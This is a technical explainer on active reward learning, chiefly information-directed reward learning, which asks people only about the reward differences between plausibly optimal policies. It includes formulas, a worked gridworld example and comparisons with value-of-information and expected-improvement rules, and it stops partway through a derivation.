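# Reward learning that asks only about differences between plausibly optimal policies

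## Why would a learner leave part of the reward unknown?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or language model, uses a person's feedback to estimate what they want. It grew out of reinforcement learning, where a program acts in an environment, collects numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The rules of chess supply these rewards, but nobody has a comparable table of numbers for driving comfortably or fetching the right food. Those numbers have to come from people, who either state them or give judgements from which a program can estimate them. People's time is expensive, so active reward learning chooses its questions carefully.

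Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain why people struggle to specify a reward function. A complete one needs a number for every situation and every action, and people find it hard to say how strongly they prefer one thing to another. People also tend to confuse the reward of a situation with its usefulness. For example, a corridor can seem good only because something good lies at the end of it. In response, Regan and Boutilier argue that a learner will often want to avoid asking about parts of the reward function, because a good decision seldom depends on all of it.

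### The task and the person in symbols

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, p_0, \gamma)$. The agent starts in a state drawn from $p_0$. In state $s$ it takes an action $a$ and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. The reward function $r$ attaches a number to what happens; Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, let it depend on the state alone, which keeps the formulas short. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its return is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that it collects:

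$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t)\right].$$

The same quantity has a second form, which matters more for choosing questions. Let $f^\pi(s)$ be the visitation frequency of state $s$, that is, how often the policy visits $s$ in discounted expectation:

$$f^\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi), \qquad G(\pi) = \sum_s f^\pi(s)\, r(s) = \langle \mathbf{f}^\pi, \mathbf{r} \rangle.$$

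The second form separates behaviour from preference. The agent can estimate $\mathbf{f}^\pi$ by running the policy and counting state visits, so it needs a person only to learn $\mathbf{r}$. To choose between two policies, the agent needs only the difference of their returns, $\langle \mathbf{f}^{\pi_1} - \mathbf{f}^{\pi_2}, \mathbf{r} \rangle$. If both policies visit a state equally often, its entry in $\mathbf{f}^{\pi_1} - \mathbf{f}^{\pi_2}$ is zero, so its reward does not affect the comparison, however large or uncertain that reward is.

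A planner is an algorithm that turns a reward function into a policy, ideally an optimal policy $\pi^*$, which has the highest possible return. Regret is the difference in return between $\pi^*$ and the policy $\pi$ that the agent actually uses, $G(\pi^*) - G(\pi)$, where $G$ is the return under the true reward. Some papers use a ratio instead of a difference, including *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020).

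A query $q$ is one question to the person, and $y$ is the answer. It may ask for a rating of a state, or for a choice between two trajectories (a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of driving). After $k$ answers the agent holds a data set $\mathcal{D}$ and a reward posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions that Bayes' rule yields:

$$P(r \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(r) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(y_i \mid q_i, r).$$

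The product form assumes that, once the reward function is fixed, one answer has no influence on the next. The factor $P(y \mid q, r)$ is a model of the person. For choices between two trajectories $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model,

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta r(\sigma_1))}{\exp(\beta r(\sigma_1)) + \exp(\beta r(\sigma_2))} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[r(\sigma_1) - r(\sigma_2)]\right)},$$

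where $r(\sigma)$ is the total reward along the trajectory and $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. With $\beta = 1$ and equal totals the model predicts a coin flip. A lead of one unit makes the better trajectory win about 73% of the time, and a lead of three units about 95%. Other models exist. Wilde and colleagues, for instance, update their estimates as if the person picked the better option with one fixed probability, no matter how close the two options are.

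In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that, with unlimited data, a person whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model reveals more about the reward than a person who never errs. The frequency of the errors shows how far apart two options are in value, whereas flawless answers reveal only their order. Order alone may not be enough when outcomes are random. For example, knowing that someone prefers steak to soup and soup to nothing doesn't settle whether to offer them soup or a coin toss between steak and nothing. As Skalse and colleagues point out, the argument depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise, and real people's errors may not follow the model.

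Two terms from information theory complete the vocabulary. The entropy of an uncertain quantity $X$ measures how spread out the agent's belief about it is,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log p(x),$$

which is zero under certainty and one bit for a fair coin. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief with variance $\sigma^2$ the corresponding formula is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e \sigma^2)$, so only the variance matters. The information gain of a query is the expected drop in entropy once the person has answered:

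$$I(X; (q, y) \mid \mathcal{D}) = H(X \mid \mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[H(X \mid \mathcal{D} \cup \{(q, y)\})\right].$$

An acquisition rule scores the possible queries and picks the next one. A natural score is the information gain about some quantity $X$, but $X$ still has to be chosen. A parameter-information rule takes $X$ to be the whole reward function, or the weights that define it. The alternative is to take $X$ to be a fact about which policy is better.

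### Two questions instead of four

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the choice with a small gridworld, a board of cells on which a robot moves one step at a time to collect food for a person. The robot has four moves and cannot pass through walls, and more food is always better. The board holds a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot does not know how much the person likes any of them, but it can ask for ratings.

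A learner that tries to learn the reward uniformly well asks for a rating of each of the four foods. On this board, however, only two policies are plausibly optimal, meaning that each is best under some reward function to which the posterior still gives appreciable probability. Both policies collect the cherry and neither collects the pear. They differ only in the apple and the corn, so two ratings are enough to choose between them, while the uniform learner asks for four.

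Suppose that both routes reach the cherry at the same step and that one ends at the apple and the other, equally late, at the corn. In the difference between their visitation frequencies, $\mathbf{f}^{\pi_1} - \mathbf{f}^{\pi_2}$, the cherry's entry is zero because its frequency is the same on both routes, and the pear's entry is zero because neither route visits it. Up to a discount factor, the difference in return is $r(\text{apple}) - r(\text{corn})$. The robot can choose the right route, with zero regret, without knowing whether the person likes cherries, because it needs only the sign of this difference. If the person could compare foods directly and never made a mistake, the single question "apple or corn?" would be enough.

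The example is an easy case for the idea because the robot has its two routes from the start. In a larger task, someone has to produce the candidate policy set, the finite list of policies that the acquisition rule compares. A poor list can make a useless question look valuable.

### Many reward functions, one best policy

The gridworld is not a freak case. Different reward functions very often have the same optimal policy, and Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which ones do. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes nothing about which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, an older result, which picks any function $\Phi$ of the state and replaces the reward of a step from $s$ to $s'$ by

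$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The return of every policy therefore shifts by the same constant, so their ranking does not change. Lowering the reward of an action that is already worse than the best one available, by any amount, also preserves the optimal policies. The general theorem covers all these cases. Two reward functions have the same optimal policies when some function $\Psi$ of the state can serve as a value function for the second reward, such that the actions that were optimal under the first attain $\Psi$ exactly and all others fall short.

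So a learner that wants an optimal policy only has to find the right group of reward functions, and questions that separate members of one group don't help it. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) criticize parameter-information rules for asking such questions. Entropy counts every parameter alike, whether it affects a handful of rare trajectories or nearly all of them, so these rules will spend a person's time on either kind.

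Wilde and colleagues show that error in the learned weights can be only loosely related to error in the resulting path. In a driving simulator, they drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared each with a simulated user's true weights. The weight error depends on the angle between the two vectors. The path error is how much worse the path produced by the drawn weights is than the best path, judged by the user's true weights. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the path errors bunched at a few values because large regions of the weight space led to practically the same drive. This happened even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously.

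A perfectly accurate reward function guarantees a perfect planner zero regret, but an almost accurate one does not, because a small error can occur exactly where two good policies differ. Low average error across the whole reward function is therefore not necessary for good behaviour, nor is it sufficient unless the error is zero. Consistent with this, Regan and Boutilier's procedure eliminated regret while 67.8% of the initial uncertainty about rewards remained. In small test worlds, Lindner and colleagues' learner found better policies than its rivals did, although its reward model was usually less accurate overall.

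How much of the reward a learner can ignore depends on what the reward is for. Ellis and colleagues stress that someone may want to use it to rank any two trajectories, good or bad. Far more of the reward is relevant to that than to finding a single best policy.

### What has to hold for this to pay off

Leaving part of the reward unknown makes sense only when queries take substantial effort to answer. Otherwise, the agent may as well ask about the pear. That effort can be computational as well as human. Regan and Boutilier consider a data centre that divides computing resources among servers, where each server must run heavy optimization and simulation to report what a given allocation is worth to it. In a small version with 900 state-action combinations, their procedure queried about 12% of them.

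Interaction with the environment has to be easy, because the agent reduces the number of questions by doing more computation and more trial runs. It must plan for many hypothetical reward functions and estimate the visitation frequencies of each resulting policy. In a simulator, this mostly uses electricity. On a physical robot, it takes time, causes wear and may lead to accidents. Lindner and colleagues concede that the assumption of easy interaction fails in many applications.

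The third condition, that the task environment stays fixed, seems to me the most likely to fail in practice. Removing one wall of the gridworld may open a route past the pear, about which the robot has learned nothing.

The reward can remain ambiguous even in places the learner has explored. Suppose that an action leads to a left room or a right room with equal chance. One reward function gives 0 for arriving in either room, and another gives +10 for the left and −10 for the right. Both average to zero, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. But if the agent moves to a building where the action always leads left, the action is worth 0 under the first function and 10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner cannot tell such pairs apart, its reward function can take essentially any value in the new environment wherever the transition probabilities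 have changed. The proof needs rewards that depend on where a step ends.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest that later versions could aim for good policies across a distribution of environments. Aiming for accurate weights instead would not clearly solve the problem. In Wilde and colleagues' driving simulator, path error in training predicted path error in new traffic situations far better than weight error did (correlations of 0.92 and 0.28). In a navigation task with penalties tied to particular areas, neither error was predictive.

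### Four families of acquisition rules

Information-directed reward learning (Lindner and colleagues) picks the query with the largest information gain about the difference in return between two plausibly optimal policies. Value-of-information rules pick the query whose answer is expected to most increase the return of the policy the agent then chooses. Policy-disagreement rules pick queries whose answers would change the agent's policy most, or places where plausibly optimal policies act differently. Maximum-regret rules present the person with two behaviours, each best under one of two plausible reward functions and poor under the other.

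## How does information-directed reward learning choose a question?

In each round of information-directed reward learning, the agent lists a few plausibly optimal policies, finds the pair whose difference in return it is most uncertain about, and asks the question it expects to reduce that uncertainty most. After the last round, it plans with its average estimate of the reward. The procedure allows any Bayesian reward model and any type of query. Lindner and colleagues developed an exact version for Gaussian beliefs and an approximate one for neural networks.

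A hat marks a quantity the agent is uncertain about. So $\hat r(s)$ is the agent's belief about the reward of state $s$, and $\hat G(\pi) = \langle \mathbf{f}^\pi, \hat{\mathbf{r}} \rangle$ is the resulting belief about the return of policy $\pi$.

### One round, step by step

The agent first builds a set of candidate policies $\Pi_c$ by Thompson sampling. It draws a reward function from the posterior, gives it to the planner, adds the resulting policy to the set, and repeats. In their experiments with Gaussian beliefs, Lindner and colleagues drew five policies per round by default. If a policy is best under reward functions that together hold 30% of the posterior probability, each draw has a 30% chance of producing it with an exact planner. Policies therefore appear about as often as they are likely to be best, and a policy that no plausible reward function favours never appears.

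The agent then runs each candidate to estimate its visitation frequencies $\mathbf{f}^\pi$. Together with the reward posterior, these frequencies give a probability distribution over the difference between any two candidates' returns. The agent picks the pair for which this distribution has the highest entropy:

$$\pi_1, \pi_2 \in \operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi, \pi' \in \Pi_c} H\big(\hat G(\pi) - \hat G(\pi') \mid \mathcal{D}\big).$$

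High entropy means that the posterior over the difference in return is wide, so choosing the wrong policy could lose a lot of return. But entropy doesn't depend on the mean, so a pair can be selected even when one policy is almost certainly better.

With the pair fixed, the agent goes through a list of possible queries $\mathcal{Q}_c$ and picks the one with the largest information gain about the difference:

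$$q^* \in \operatorname*{argmax}_{q \in \mathcal{Q}_c} I\big(\hat G(\pi_1) - \hat G(\pi_2); (q, \hat y) \mid \mathcal{D}\big).$$

The answer $\hat y$ carries a hat because the person has not given it yet, and the formula averages over what it might be.

Lindner and colleagues stress that learning the difference between two returns is not the same as learning both returns. In the food gridworld, an agent trying to estimate both returns accurately would have good reason to ask about the cherry, even though the cherry's reward cancels out of the difference.

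The person answers, and the agent updates the reward posterior by Bayes' rule. It may also draw new candidate policies before the next round. It stops after a fixed number of queries or on reaching some convergence criterion. Finally it computes the posterior mean of the reward, $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$, and returns the policy that the planner finds for it. Planning with the mean is the right thing to do here, because return is linear in the rewards:

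$$\mathbb{E}[\hat G(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}] = \langle \mathbf{f}^\pi, \mathbb{E}[\hat{\mathbf{r}} \mid \mathcal{D}] \rangle = \langle \mathbf{f}^\pi, \bar{\mathbf{r}} \rangle.$$

The best policy for the mean reward therefore also has the highest expected return, averaged over every reward function the agent still considers possible.

The procedure doesn't specify how to build the list $\mathcal{Q}_c$, but the acquisition rule can only choose a good question if the list contains one. In small worlds, Lindner and colleagues listed every possible query. In larger ones, they took states or clips of behaviour from runs of the current best policy, the candidate policies, or a separate policy that explores the environment.

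### Why not ask which policy is best?

If the aim is to find the best policy, the obvious thing to learn about is its identity, $\hat\pi^*$. The agent would then pick its query by

$$q^* \in \operatorname*{argmax}_{q \in \mathcal{Q}_c} I\big(\hat\pi^*; (q, \hat y) \mid \mathcal{D}\big).$$

Lindner and colleagues considered this rule and rejected it for two reasons, one of which is computational. The agent would need a probability for every policy and would have to work out how every possible answer changes those probabilities. Their test gridworlds have 100 cells and five actions, which makes $5^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{70}$.

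A short list of candidates would avoid the counting problem, but it would not address the other objection, that a policy's identity carries no information about how much return is lost by choosing the wrong policy. Suppose that two routes lead to two apples from the same tree, and that the difference in return has mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. Two other routes lead to very different meals, and the difference has mean zero and standard deviation 1. In each pair, the two routes are equally likely to be better, so the identity of the better route has one bit of entropy. A question that settles which route is better therefore provides one bit of information in both cases, even though choosing the wrong apple would reduce the return very little.

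The entropy of the difference tells the two cases apart. By the Gaussian formula $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e \sigma^2)$, it is about 1.4 nats for the meals and −3.2 nats for the apples. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative.)

The amount of return at stake matters only when the agent picks the pair of policies. For a fixed pair, information gain measures a relative reduction in uncertainty, so it would be the same if the difference in return were a hundred times smaller. An agent that searched over pairs and queries together for the largest information gain might well ask about the two apples, because that question is easy to settle. Picking the pair first, by entropy, prevents this.

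Splitting the search into two separate choices means considering one pair at a time, which can miss a question that would help with several pairs at once. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the split search as an approximation to a min-max problem from the theory of bandits, which are problems of repeated choice under uncertainty. In the min-max problem, the learner distributes its queries to make the largest remaining uncertainty about any pair of options as small as possible. Lindner judges this infeasible to solve for reward learning.

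### Gaussian beliefs turn entropy into variance

Entropies and information gains are usually hard to compute. They become easy when the belief about the reward is a Gaussian process, meaning that the rewards of any finite set of states have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel $k(s, s')$ sets the prior covariance between the rewards of two states, and so determines how much an answer about one state changes the belief about the other.

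Two kernels from Lindner and colleagues' experiments show the range. In a world that consists of a chain of states, they used

$$k(s, s') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{d(s, s')^2}{2 l^2}\right),$$

where $d$ counts the steps between the states and $l = 3$. The rewards of neighbouring states then have a correlation of about 0.95, and states six steps apart about 0.14, so one rating informs the agent about a whole stretch of the chain. In their gridworlds the kernel is 1 if both cells hold the same type of object and 0 otherwise. Rating one apple there informs the agent about every apple and about nothing else.

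Let $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the rewards after the answers so far, and let $\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{f}^{\pi_1} - \mathbf{f}^{\pi_2}$ be the difference in visitation frequencies. The difference in return is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian rewards, and any such sum is itself Gaussian:

$$\hat G(\pi_1) - \hat G(\pi_2) = \mathbf{v}^\top \hat{\mathbf{r}} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mathbf{v}^\top \boldsymbol\mu,\; \mathbf{v}^\top \Sigma \mathbf{v}\big).$$

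Its entropy is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e\, \mathbf{v}^\top \Sigma \mathbf{v})$. Because the logarithm is increasing, the pair with the highest entropy is the pair with the largest variance $\mathbf{v}^\top \Sigma \mathbf{v}$.

The choice of query simplifies in the same way. The entropy before the answer is the same for every query, so the query with the largest information gain is the one that leaves the least entropy, and therefore the least variance:

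$$q^* \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{q \in \mathcal{Q}_c} \operatorname{Var}\big[\hat G(\pi_1) - \hat G(\pi_2) \mid \mathcal{D} \cup \{(q, \hat y)\}\big].$$

The environment affects the calculation only through $\mathbf{v}$. A state that both policies visit equally often has zero weight, but uncertainty about its reward can still matter if that reward covaries with the reward of a state that the policies visit unequally.

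### Ratings and comparisons as one kind of query

All of this depends on the belief staying Gaussian after each answer. Lindner and colleagues prove that it does for what they call linear reward queries. Such a query consists of some states $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and weights $c_1, \dots, c_N$, and the answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus Gaussian noise:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\, r(s_j) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_n^2).$$

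The proof first shows that a weighted sum of Gaussian rewards plus Gaussian noise is jointly Gaussian with the rewards, then uses the fact that conditioning one part of a joint Gaussian on another gives a Gaussian.

Several common questions fit this form. Rating a single state gives that state a weight of 1. Rating a trajectory gives every state along it a weight of 1, so the answer is the total reward. Comparing two states gives one a weight of 1 and the other a weight of −1, and comparing two trajectories gives these weights to the states along each.

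Comparisons need an extra approximation, since people usually say which option they prefer and not by how much. Lindner and colleagues code the answer as $+1$ or $-1$ and assume, for rewards between 0 and 1, that

$$P(y = 1) = \frac{1 + r(s_a) - r(s_b)}{2}.$$

The average answer is then exactly $r(s_a) - r(s_b)$, as a linear query requires. The noise around that average is bounded, not Gaussian, but information-directed reward learning treats it as Gaussian. This model of the person differs from the Bradley-Terry model mainly when one option is much better than the other. With $\beta = 2$, the choice probabilities in the two models have the same slope where the rewards are equal. When one option's reward is higher by 1, the person always picks it under the linear model, but only about 88% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. Using the Bradley-Terry model directly would make the exact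 calculation impossible and require approximate inference.

The effect of an answer now has a closed form. Write $\mathbf{c}$ for the vector of query weights, with zeros for states outside the query. After the answer, the variance of the difference in return is

$$\mathbf{v}^\top \Sigma' \mathbf{v} = \mathbf{v}^\top \Sigma \mathbf{v} - \frac{(\mathbf{v}^\top \Sigma \mathbf{c})^2}{\mathbf{c}^\top \Sigma \mathbf{c} + \sigma_n^2},$$

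and the information gain is

$$I = \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{\mathbf{v}^\top \Sigma \mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}^\top \Sigma' \mathbf{v}} = -\frac{1}{2} \log(1 - \rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the answer and the difference in return. The agent should therefore ask the question whose answer correlates most strongly with the difference, whether positively or negatively.

A parameter-information rule uses a different score, $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + \mathbf{c}^\top \Sigma \mathbf{c} / \sigma_n^2)$. This score does not contain $\mathbf{v}$ and is highest for the question whose answer is hardest to predict.

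The formula for the remaining variance does not include the answer $y$, so the agent can score a query without considering each possible reply. If the set of candidate policies and the kernel are fixed, the agent could also choose all its questions before the person answers any of them. Answers affect later questions only by shifting the posterior mean, which changes the reward functions that Thompson sampling draws and therefore the policies being compared.

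### The food gridworld in numbers

Suppose that the robot's beliefs about the four foods are independent. The prior variance is 1 for the apple and the corn, and 4 for the cherry and the pear, about which the robot knows less. The noise variance is 0.25 for every question. As before, one route collects the cherry and the apple, and the other collects the cherry and the corn. With the foods in the order cherry, pear, apple, corn, and discounting left aside,

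$$\mathbf{v} = (0, 0, 1, -1)^\top, \qquad \mathbf{v}^\top \Sigma \mathbf{v} = 1 + 1 = 2.$$

The table scores seven possible questions, with information gain in nats.

| Question | Gain about all rewards | Variance of the difference afterwards | Gain about the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the cherry | 1.42 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Rate the pear | 1.42 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Rate the apple | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
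| Rate the corn | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Rate the whole apple route | 1.52 | 1.81 | 0.05 |
| Compare cherry with pear | 1.75 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Compare apple with corn | 1.10 | 0.22 | 1.10 |

For the apple rating, the answer has variance $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$ and covariance 1 with the difference in return. The variance of the difference therefore falls by $1^2 / 1.25 = 0.8$, from 2 to 1.2, and the gain is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2 / 1.2) = 0.26$.

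If every question in the table were available, the parameter-information rule would select a comparison of the cherry and the pear, which yields 1.75 nats of information about the rewards and none about the route. If only single-food ratings were available, it would select ratings of the cherry and the pear first, and after those two questions the variance of the difference would still be 2. The information-directed rule would select ratings of the apple and the corn, which would reduce the variance to 0.4.

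Trying to learn both returns would also make the robot ask the wrong question. Of the four single-food ratings, the cherry's gives the most joint information about the two returns, 0.91 nats against 0.29 for the apple's.

Comparing apple with corn is the best question because it measures the difference directly, so all 1.10 nats of information from the answer concern the decision. Asking the person to compare both complete routes would work equally well if the noise were the same, because the cherry is on both routes and its weights of 1 and −1 would cancel. Asking the person to rate one complete route is far less useful, because most of the variation in the answer would come from the cherry.

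Suppose the person replies that the apple is 1.5 units better than the corn. The mean of the difference rises from 0 to 1.33 and its standard deviation falls to 0.47, so the probability that the apple route is better is about 99.8%. If the robot had instead asked for a rating of the apple and heard 1.5, that probability would be only about 86%, because the person might like the corn a lot too.

These figures assume that the person can say how much better the apple is. A plain answer of "apple" or "corn" carries at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, because it has only two possible values. The linear model therefore overstates how informative such an answer is if it uses the small noise variance of a numerical rating. The answer needs a larger noise variance, and with enough extra noise, a careful rating could be more informative than a comparison.

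Rating the apple gains 0.26 nats, and rating the corn afterwards gains another 0.55. The second rating gains more because, while the corn is unknown, even perfect knowledge of the apple leaves half the variance in place. The rule scores each question alone, one step ahead, so the first rating's score doesn't include the way it makes the second more useful. This does no harm on this board, but the rule could choose a single mediocre question over two that are valuable only as a pair.

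Rating the cherry can still be useful under other beliefs. If someone who likes cherries tends to like apples too, with a correlation of 0.5, then the cherry's rating reveals a little about the apple and provides 0.06 nats of information about the decision.

With more than two routes, the pair the robot examines changes as answers come in. If a third route collects the cherry and then a plum, also with variance 1, the difference between any two routes starts with a variance of 2. The robot might begin by comparing apple with corn. The answer reduces the variance of the apple-corn difference to 0.22, but reduces the variances of the apple-plum and corn-plum differences only to 1.56. In the next round, the robot picks one of the two pairs that include the plum route and asks about the plum.

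No question, in the table or elsewhere, can give more information about the difference than about the rewards as a whole. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2020) proves this inequality for "directed information gain", the same criterion applied to a wider class of problems in which a learner sees only indirect evidence about what its choices are worth. Bad choices made during learning count against that paper's learner, so it weighs information against regret, whereas Lindner and colleagues judge only the final policy and can maximize information alone.

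A similar contrast arises when the person demonstrates behaviour instead of answering questions. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers an apprentice that chooses the starting state for each demonstration. An apprentice that maximizes information about the reward may request demonstrations that clarify the rewards of states it already knows to avoid. The paper still recommends maximizing this information when the goal is to learn the reward function itself, as in research on animal behaviour.

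### The version for neural networks

A Gaussian process needs a kernel, which means that someone has to decide in advance which states resemble each other. For a simulated robot with many joints that is hard to do well. Lindner and colleagues' second version learns the resemblance from the answers with a small neural network, which has two layers of 64 units. The network turns an observation $o$ and an action $a$ into a list of features $\phi(o, a)$, and its last layer combines them into a reward:

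$$\hat r(o, a) = \theta^\top \phi(o, a).$$

The person compares two clips of behaviour, each 40 time steps long. The agent trains the features and the last layer together to fit the Bradley-Terry model to the person's choices, with a penalty on large weights.

Training yields a single best estimate $\hat\theta$, but the acquisition rule needs a distribution. To get one, the agent freezes the features and treats only the last layer as uncertain. It then applies the Laplace approximation, which replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The sharper the peak, the narrower the Gaussian:

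$$P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, H^{-1}), \qquad H = -\nabla_\theta^2 \log P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\big|_{\theta = \hat\theta}.$$

Lindner and colleagues print $H$ without the minus sign. The sign is needed because the log posterior curves downwards at its peak, so omitting it would give the covariance matrix negative variances.

For Bradley-Terry comparisons with $\beta = 1$, the matrix works out to

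$$H = 2\lambda \mathbf{1} + \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\, \mathbf{d}_i \mathbf{d}_i^\top.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the difference between the summed features of the two clips in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip. Each comparison makes the agent more certain about one direction in feature space.

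The rest follows the Gaussian case. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ is now the difference between two policies' expected discounted feature totals. The agent picks the pair of candidates with the largest $\mathbf{v}^\top H^{-1} \mathbf{v}$. For each possible comparison, it adds the corresponding term to $H$ to get $H_q$, and it prefers comparisons with a small $\mathbf{v}^\top H_q^{-1} \mathbf{v}$. As in the exact version, the agent doesn't need to know which clip the person will choose, because the added term is the same either way.

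Unlike in the exact version, the agent's current estimate of the reward directly affects the score. The factor $p(1 - p)$ is 0.25 when the model assigns both answers equal probability and about 0.05 when it assigns one answer a probability of 95%. Other things being equal, the agent therefore chooses the question whose answer is less predictable.

The agent maintains three candidate policies throughout, because training a new policy for every draw from the posterior would take too long at this scale. At intervals it draws three new weight vectors from $\mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, H^{-1})$ and continues training each candidate on the reward function defined by one of these vectors. It also trains a main policy on the best estimate $\hat\theta$. It trains all four policies with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies.

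To find questions, the agent runs the main policy and the three candidates, cuts the recordings into clips, and pairs the clips at random. It scores the pairs and sends the highest-scoring ones to the person as a batch. The agent collects a quarter of all comparisons before policy training starts and the rest at a rate proportional to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of training steps so far. After each batch, it retrains the reward network and recomputes $H$.

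The agent scores each pair of clips separately, so two nearly identical pairs can both get a high score and end up in the same batch, even though the second adds much less information once the person has answered the first. Re-scoring the remaining pairs after each selection would avoid this but take more computation. The agent could re-score them even before the person replies, because the updated $H$ does not depend on the replies.

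Restricting the uncertainty to the last layer is a more serious simplification. If the network gives the apple and the corn the same features, every possible $\theta$ assigns them the same reward, so $\mathbf{v}$ is zero for the two routes and the posterior contains no uncertainty about which is better. The robot would then have no reason to ask which route is better, even though that is the one thing it needs to know. Retraining can give the two foods different features, but only if the person's answers to other questions happen to require it.

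## How do rules based on expected improvement differ?

Information-directed reward learning measures how much an answer would teach the agent about a difference in return. A value-of-information rule measures how much return the agent can expect to gain from the answer. If the agent had to stop asking now, it would use the policy with the highest expected return under its posterior. One more answer might change which policy that is, and the value of information is the expected rise in return:

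$$\mathrm{VOI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\hat G(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D} \cup \{(q, y)\}\big]\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\hat G(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}\big].$$

In the first term the agent hears the answer before choosing a policy, and in the second it chooses without it. The value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. It is zero when no possible answer would change the policy, even if the answer would reveal a lot about the reward. The value is also in units of return, so if someone values the person's time in the same units, the agent can tell when to stop asking. Information gain is measured in nats, so it can't be compared with the person's time in this way.

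### Searching for the highest reward

"Expected improvement" usually refers to a different rule. It comes from Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for finding the best input to a function that is expensive to evaluate. There, expected improvement is the average amount by which the next measurement will beat the highest one so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Lindner and colleagues applied this rule to rewards as one of their baselines. Suppose the agent predicts that a rating will have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the highest rating so far is $y_{\max}$. With $L = \mu - y_{\max}$, the score is

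$$\mathrm{EI}(q) = L\,\Phi(L/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(L/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. (Lindner and colleagues print the variance where the usual formula has the standard deviation, and they subtract a further 0.001 from $L$.) The rule works only with numerical answers, since a comparison gives no number to beat.

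Looking for the highest reward makes sense if the agent can go to the best state and stay there. Lindner and colleagues built a small environment called Junction in which it can't. A corridor of 15 states leads to a fork with two branches of five states each. Every state on branch B has a reward of 0.8. On branch A the rewards rise from 0.26 at the entrance through 0.48, 0.66 and 0.81 to 0.91 at the far end, and average 0.62. Inside a branch, the agent moves to either neighbouring state with equal probability, whatever action it takes. Its only real decision is which branch to enter, and B is the better choice even though the highest single reward is on A.

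Suppose the agent has already found the reward of 0.91, so expected improvement gives credit only for ratings above that. Two other states on branch A are still unrated. The one near the peak has a predicted reward of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the one near the entrance has a predicted reward of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their expected improvement scores are 0.017 and 0.002, so the agent asks about the state near the peak. But if the agent would spend about the same time in each state, the one near the entrance adds three times as much uncertainty (in standard deviations) to the branch's return. A low rating there would be good evidence for choosing B, but expected improvement gives no credit for low ratings.

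This wastes questions, but the agent still plans with its average estimate of the reward, so it will choose B once it has learned enough about the poor states on A. In 30 simulated runs of Junction, Lindner and colleagues found that the information-directed rule led to better policies with fewer questions than the baselines.

### A wide difference can already be settled

For a choice between two policies, the value of information has a short formula when beliefs are Gaussian. Let the difference in return, $\hat G(\pi_1) - \hat G(\pi_2)$, have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Without further information, the agent picks $\pi_1$ if $m$ is positive and $\pi_2$ otherwise, which earns it $\max(m, 0)$ more than always using $\pi_2$. If it could learn the difference exactly, it would pick $\pi_1$ whenever the difference was positive, and its expected advantage over $\pi_2$ would be $m\Phi(m/s)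 + s\varphi(m/s)$. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the value of perfect information:

$$s\,\varphi(m/s) - |m|\,\Phi(-|m|/s).$$

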